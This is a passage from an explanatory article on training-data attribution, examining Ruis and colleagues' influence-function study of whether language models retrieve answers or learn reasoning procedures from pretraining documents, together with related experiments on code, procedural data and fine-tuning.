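Li and colleagues also make the more basic objection that changes in parameters don't reliably reflect changes in behaviour. Harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved Llama 2's parameters equally far, but only harmful fine-tuning undid its safety training. This is weak evidence against the formula, because the formula depends on which direction the parameters move as well as how far.

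Other evidence is also mixed. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the real effects of reweighting or filtering training data. The best evidence in favour comes from *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), in which Dai, Zhou and colleagues ran the kind of experiment that Ruis and colleagues lacked the resources to run. They trained small models from scratch on Wikipedia and used EK-FAC to find the 60,000 sentences that most supported a grammatical rule without directly illustrating it. Retraining without those sentences reduced accuracy more than removing similar random sentences did, for all 15 grammatical phenomena and in all five models. The median difference was about 12 points. Their models had 67 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as Ruis's smaller model.

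High scores may still be hard to interpret. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, object that Ruis and colleagues did not verify that highly ranked documents have the property that matters for the answer. They trained pairs of small models, one with and one without the sentences that supported particular facts or illustrated particular grammatical rules, and looked at facts that only the model with the full data had learned. With K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, 19% of the sentences ranked in the top ten for influence mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned one. The method usually found relevant text, but often not text that stated the fact. A model may therefore have learned an answer from documents that state it, even if none of them rank near the top.

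Repetition makes such documents harder to find. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts, so they knew which documents contained each one. EK-FAC found 70% of the right documents when one document taught each fact, but only 45% when 50 documents did. The team traced much of the problem to two causes. The useful evidence is often in a few tokens, and the rest of the document obscures it. The standard loss also gives very small gradients for tokens that the model already predicts confidently. Using a different loss to calculate the gradients and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods.

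Ruis and colleagues used the standard loss and scored whole documents, which could bias their results against finding retrieval. A statement such as 3 * 7 = 21 is short, probably very common in pretraining text, and easy for a trained model to predict, so the documents that taught it could get low scores even if the model had memorised it. The factual queries only partly guard against this, because far fewer documents are likely to give the height of Mount Everest than 3 * 7 = 21. Recalculating the rankings with the improved method would show how much this matters.

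## What the traced documents show about reasoning

Documents that state the answer to a step such as 7 - 4 rarely ranked near the top, though Ruis had expected them to. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models had learned procedures from documents that work through similar problems, rather than retrieving such answers. They base this conclusion on five findings, some much stronger than others.

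### The same documents influence similar questions

If a model applies one procedure to every slope question, a document that helps with one of them should help with the rest. The team therefore calculated how closely the influence scores for each pair of queries correlate across all 5 million documents. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

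One pair of questions for the 35B model asks for the slope of the line through (94, 62) and (95, 19), and of the line through (90, 20) and (94, 64). The slope is the change in y divided by the change in x:

- (19 - 62) / (95 - 94) = -43 / 1 = -43
- (64 - 20) / (94 - 90) = 44 / 4 = 11

The model wrote out both solutions in the same words, changing only the numbers. The documents' scores for the two solutions correlate at 0.89, so documents that made one solution more likely generally also made the other more likely. A document that just stated the result of 19 - 62 would have helped with only the first solution.

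Ruis and colleagues report that such correlations are statistically significant, but with 5 million documents even a correlation of 0.001 would be. Their size is more informative. For each type of question, the team found the highest correlation with any query of a different kind, which for the 35B model's slope questions was 0.30. They then counted how many pairs within the type exceeded that benchmark:

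| Model | Type of question | Pairs above the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | Arithmetic | 84 of 190 |
| 7B | Slopes | 120 of 190 |
| 7B | Factual | 5 of 780 |
| 35B | Slopes | 138 of 190 |
| 35B | Linear equations | 34 of 190 |
| 35B | Factual | none of 780 |

The evidence is good for slopes, fair for arithmetic and poor for linear equations. The team attributes the linear-equation correlations mainly to superficial similarities. It also notes that the 35B model was less reliable on these problems, reaching 80% accuracy only when the answer was positive and the unknown was called x.

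Layout affects the slope results too. Two of the 7B model's slope solutions use the same method and reach the same answer, -22, but one has fewer line breaks, and their scores correlate at only 0.55. The control queries don't fully separate method from wording. In one control, the slope is given as -22 and the model only has to repeat it. The scores for this query correlate with those for the real slope questions at 0.05 on average, compared with 0.32 among the slope questions themselves. But the model's reply also shares much less text with the real solutions than they share with one another.

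The numbers in a solution hardly seem to affect the correlations. Ruis and colleagues suggest that the attention layers, which their scores leave out, might determine the numbers. If so, the scores may reflect how the models learned to set out a solution more than how they got the arithmetic right.

The documents that matter also differ between the two models. Their document scores for the 20 slope questions they shared have an average correlation of just 0.03. The team relates this to Grosse and colleagues' earlier finding that larger models draw on more abstractly related text. The low correlation is still surprising if both models learned the same simple formula from the same documents.

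### How much each document matters

Individual documents generally had less influence per nat on reasoning than on factual answers, and their total influence varied less across reasoning questions than across factual ones. Both differences were larger in the 35B model. Ruis and colleagues infer that a factual answer depends on specific documents, which may or may not be in the sample, while reasoning depends on a more general set.

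Documents also had more influence per nat on the control queries than on the reasoning queries, even though the models can answer the control queries without recalling anything. High influence per nat is therefore not a reliable sign of retrieval from memory. Length may explain part of the difference, because the reasoning completions are long and formulaic while most of the others are short. Dividing influence by nats makes long and short completions comparable only if influence tends to grow in proportion to nats.

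In the 35B model, influence was slightly more concentrated for reasoning than for factual recall. The team had expected it to be more spread out, as it should be if reasoning draws on many documents that each contribute a little. Within the top 500 documents, the scores fall roughly as a power of rank, with an average exponent of -0.36 for reasoning questions that the model got right and -0.32 for factual ones. On those curves, the 100th document has about 19% of the top document's score for reasoning and 23% for facts.

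Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may have to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence over many copies. They also consider noise as an explanation. For example, the top document for the slope question with the most concentrated influence was a page about a 1946 lunar eclipse. But they note that noise should affect factual questions just as much.

### Where the answers appear

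The difference between reasoning and factual questions is clearest in the search for answers. The team searched the 500 highest-ranked documents for each query using keywords and Command R+, a larger Cohere model, and then read through the hits. For a reasoning question, they counted the answer as found if the documents together contained every step.

The researchers found the answer in the traced documents for 55% of factual queries with the 7B model and 30% with the 35B model. For reasoning queries, the figures were 7.4% and zero. According to Ruis's post about the study, these percentages cover only the queries a model answered correctly. For facts, that makes 11 and 6 queries out of 20. The gap between the two models means little, because the larger one had more obscure questions, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened.

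For the question about the world's tallest mountain, the answer appeared in the documents ranked first, fourth, sixth and seventh. The first was a trivia list that included almost the same question. The 7.4% for reasoning comes from two arithmetic problems. One was (5 - 3) * 12, for which the second-ranked document was a worksheet on the order of operations that happens to require 5 - 3. That worksheet was in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic queries, so it probably ranked high because it shows how to handle brackets.

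The answers to the other problems might have been missing from the sample. To check, the team searched part of the remaining documents and found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic queries. For example, a page containing 5 + 4 = 9 ranked 2,140th for the query involving that step.

An appendix to the paper gives a less tidy picture. It counts all the documents that the team found to contain an answer, and how many of them ranked in the top 0.02%, or roughly the top 1,000:

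| Model | Documents answering a factual query | Documents answering a reasoning step |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 35 of 73 in the top 0.02% | 9 of 43 in the top 0.02% |
| 35B | 15 of 17 in the top 0.02% | 4 of 7 in the top 0.02% |

Documents with factual answers still rank high more often, but 4 of the 7 documents with step answers also rank high, which is hard to explain if step answers don't matter. If rank had nothing to do with content, almost none would be that high. However, the numbers are tiny, and the four documents together don't give a full answer to any question. The team also searched the top of the rankings more thoroughly than the rest, which inflates the shares in both columns. A page that states one subtraction often contains many others, so it may have ranked high for its general subject. Even so, the counts are still consistent with a mixed strategy, in which a model follows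 a learned order of steps and recalls some of the results.

### What the influential documents contain

Many of the top documents for the slope questions show how to calculate a slope. One contains a JavaScript function that divides `y2 - y1` by `x2 - x1`, and another is a multiple-choice question whose correct option is the same formula. Such documents appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope queries in the 7B model and for all 20 in the 35B model. The team found 20 different documents of this kind, 7 with code and 13 with equations. Six of them appeared in the top 100 for both models, a slightly greater overlap than the models' overall correlation suggests.

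To cover the other tasks, the team had Command R+ label how each of the top 500 documents related to its query. For arithmetic, it labelled nearly half of the pairs as showing similar operations on other numbers, such as much larger ones. For linear equations, the most common label was for text that contains equations but doesn't solve them, which is weak evidence that the model learned a method there. The labels are rough, and the team had to discard the one for step-by-step reasoning because Command R+ applied it to almost everything.

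A high rank doesn't prove that the slope documents taught the models the formula. Retraining the models without those documents would test this directly. Sindlinger and colleagues used this method to study facts and grammatical rules in small models, but they warn that it works only when the property being studied depends on particular examples. A model that can piece a procedure together from many kinds of text might do just as well without the obvious sources.

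Code is the other prominent type of material. For the 7B model, material from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, was 50 times as common among the top 50 documents for reasoning queries as in the pretraining data. For the 35B model, it was 62 times as common. Between the top 5,000 and the top 50,000 documents, other code was about twice as common as expected for reasoning queries and half as common as expected for factual queries.

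Code is as overrepresented at the bottom of the rankings, among the documents that made the models' solutions less likely, as it is at the top. Stack Exchange and other code are also overrepresented for the reasoning control queries, which require no calculation. The finding therefore shows that code strongly affects this kind of text, sometimes making it more likely and sometimes less. The evidence that code improves reasoning comes from other experiments cited by Ruis and colleagues, who leave open which kinds of code help and which do harm.

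### Documents outside the sample

The models may in fact retrieve, but from documents so rare that none of the decisive ones were among the 5 million the study ranked, which would reverse the conclusion. Reasoning would then appear to depend weakly on many documents only because the important ones were missing.

Ruis and colleagues raise this objection themselves but consider it unlikely. The top documents are clearly relevant, they argue, and the sample contained answers to many of the steps, but these answers mostly ranked low. They also point to the strong correlations within each task, and to the control queries, which look similar but don't show the same patterns. They find it implausible that a model would depend on rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers.

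These replies are strongest for arithmetic. For the slope and linear-equation questions, the team found answers to only three steps in documents ranked outside the top 500. Slope questions use numbers up to 100, so any one subtraction is less common in ordinary text, and the sample offers little chance to see whether its answer would have ranked high. Yet the best evidence from correlations and formulas comes from the slope questions. The correlations can't rule out the objection either, because they compare only documents in the sample.

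### What Ruis does and doesn't conclude

The paper's main claim is that models can, in principle, reason by combining procedures from many documents. Ruis and colleagues present their findings as evidence for this, not proof. They don't deny that contamination is a problem, that models' reasoning is brittle, or that it depends on how common similar problems are in the training data. They also accept that models sometimes retrieve answers. Ruis writes in her post that she would expect a model to memorise the answers to particular questions if they occurred often enough. She thinks contamination probably raises scores on the contaminated benchmark and makes reasoning less robust in general.

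Ruis and her colleagues found no evidence of transfer between tasks. Documents that influenced the slope questions had no similar influence on the linear equations, although both involve subtraction and division. The models seem to have learned a method for each type of problem. Ruis thinks people can do more than this, and adds that a language model without tools doesn't reason formally, in the sense of applying a program to variables. She is still optimistic, and asks whether some kind of data, perhaps code, could teach larger models many types of reasoning at once.

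She also concludes that if models learn procedures, developers don't need pretraining data that covers every case, and could concentrate on text that demonstrates procedures for many kinds of problems.

Besides retrieving answers or applying a general procedure, a model could rely on rules of thumb. Cook and colleagues cite research which found that language models often do arithmetic with a collection of such rules instead of an explicit algorithm. Documents full of worked sums could teach either, so it's hard to tell from influence scores which one a model learned.

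### Tests that control the training data

The models in the tracing study were trained on both formulas and worked examples, so the study can't show whether a description of a procedure is enough to teach it. Cook and colleagues tested this by controlling exactly what their models were trained on. They generated 1,000 small Python functions with invented names, such as Blaankle, which doubles a number and returns its absolute value.

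The main experiment trained a model in two stages, first on the code of 100 functions with worked examples of what they do, then on the code of 100 other functions without examples. The model then had to work out the second group's results for given inputs. Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, got 37% right, up from none before training. Either stage alone achieved little. After the first stage, training on a single function's code worked about as well as training on up to 100 worked examples of that function.

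Python code also taught the models better than equivalent descriptions in English, though the gap was smaller in larger models. This advantage is one possible reason for code's strong influence in the tracing study. In another test, GPT-4o learned invented ciphers that shift the letters of the alphabet. Its accuracy varied less across shifts when it had trained on the cipher's code than when it had trained on examples heavily skewed toward a few shifts, as examples on the web are.

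This is much stronger evidence that a model can turn a description into an ability than a ranking is. It is limited as evidence about pretraining, because Cook and colleagues fine-tuned models that were already trained and presented the material in a deliberate order. When they mixed all the material together, as in pretraining, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model approached the accuracy of the two-stage version only after seeing the same code many more times, in varied prompts.

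Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, use the word "procedural" differently. Their procedural data is the output of simple algorithms, such as sequences of balanced brackets or lists with the duplicates removed, and carries no meaning. Adding as little as 0.1% to 0.3% of this data before ordinary pretraining improved small models' predictions of natural language, code and mathematics. These models predicted as well as models trained without procedural data while using only 55% as much ordinary English text, 67% as much code or 86% as much mathematics. In tests on simple algorithmic tasks, the benefit disappeared when the team shuffled the sequences, so it depended on their structure.

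The experiment supports the general idea that models can learn reusable skills separately from facts, but it doesn't show that they learn slopes from formulas, and mathematics benefited least. Ruis's scores in the tracing study leave out the attention layers. In this experiment, the useful part of what the models had learned was mainly in those layers on most of the algorithmic tasks and on pure code.

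*LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on invented algorithms written only in Python could then use them in other programming languages. In this case, what the models learned didn't depend on the form in which they had seen it, unlike the correlations that depended on line breaks.

### Tracing fine-tuning and the role of reinforcement learning

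Ruis and colleagues suggested also applying their method to fine-tuning data, and Kou, Tian and colleagues did so in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025). They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on mathematics and programming problems and used EK-FAC to score each example's influence on correct answers. Examples from the same subject had the most influence, but each subject also helped with the other. The tracing study didn't find this kind of transfer between slopes and linear equations, but those topics are narrower, and the fine-tuning examples came with explanations or instructions.

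The team then tested whether the scores could help them choose better training data. In a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hard mathematics problems had the most influence on mathematics, and easy programming problems had the most influence on programming. The team replaced the easy mathematics problems in the training data with hard ones and the hard programming problems with easy ones, then fine-tuned the model again. Accuracy rose from 10% to 20% on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, and from 33.8% to 35.3% on a programming benchmark. The first gain is only about three more problems out of 30, and the second is small. Still, improving the training data is a harder test of the scores than finding documents that look relevant.

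Ruis and colleagues traced models that had undergone only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Today's reasoning models also go through extensive reinforcement learning, which strengthens the attempts that lead to correct answers. Some of what shapes their reasoning therefore comes from their own output rather than from pretraining documents. The two kinds of learning can work together. In another experiment by Cook and colleagues, models first learned the code of every function and then practised running only some of them. Practice through reinforcement learning also made them better at running the others, and did so faster than imitating worked solutions.
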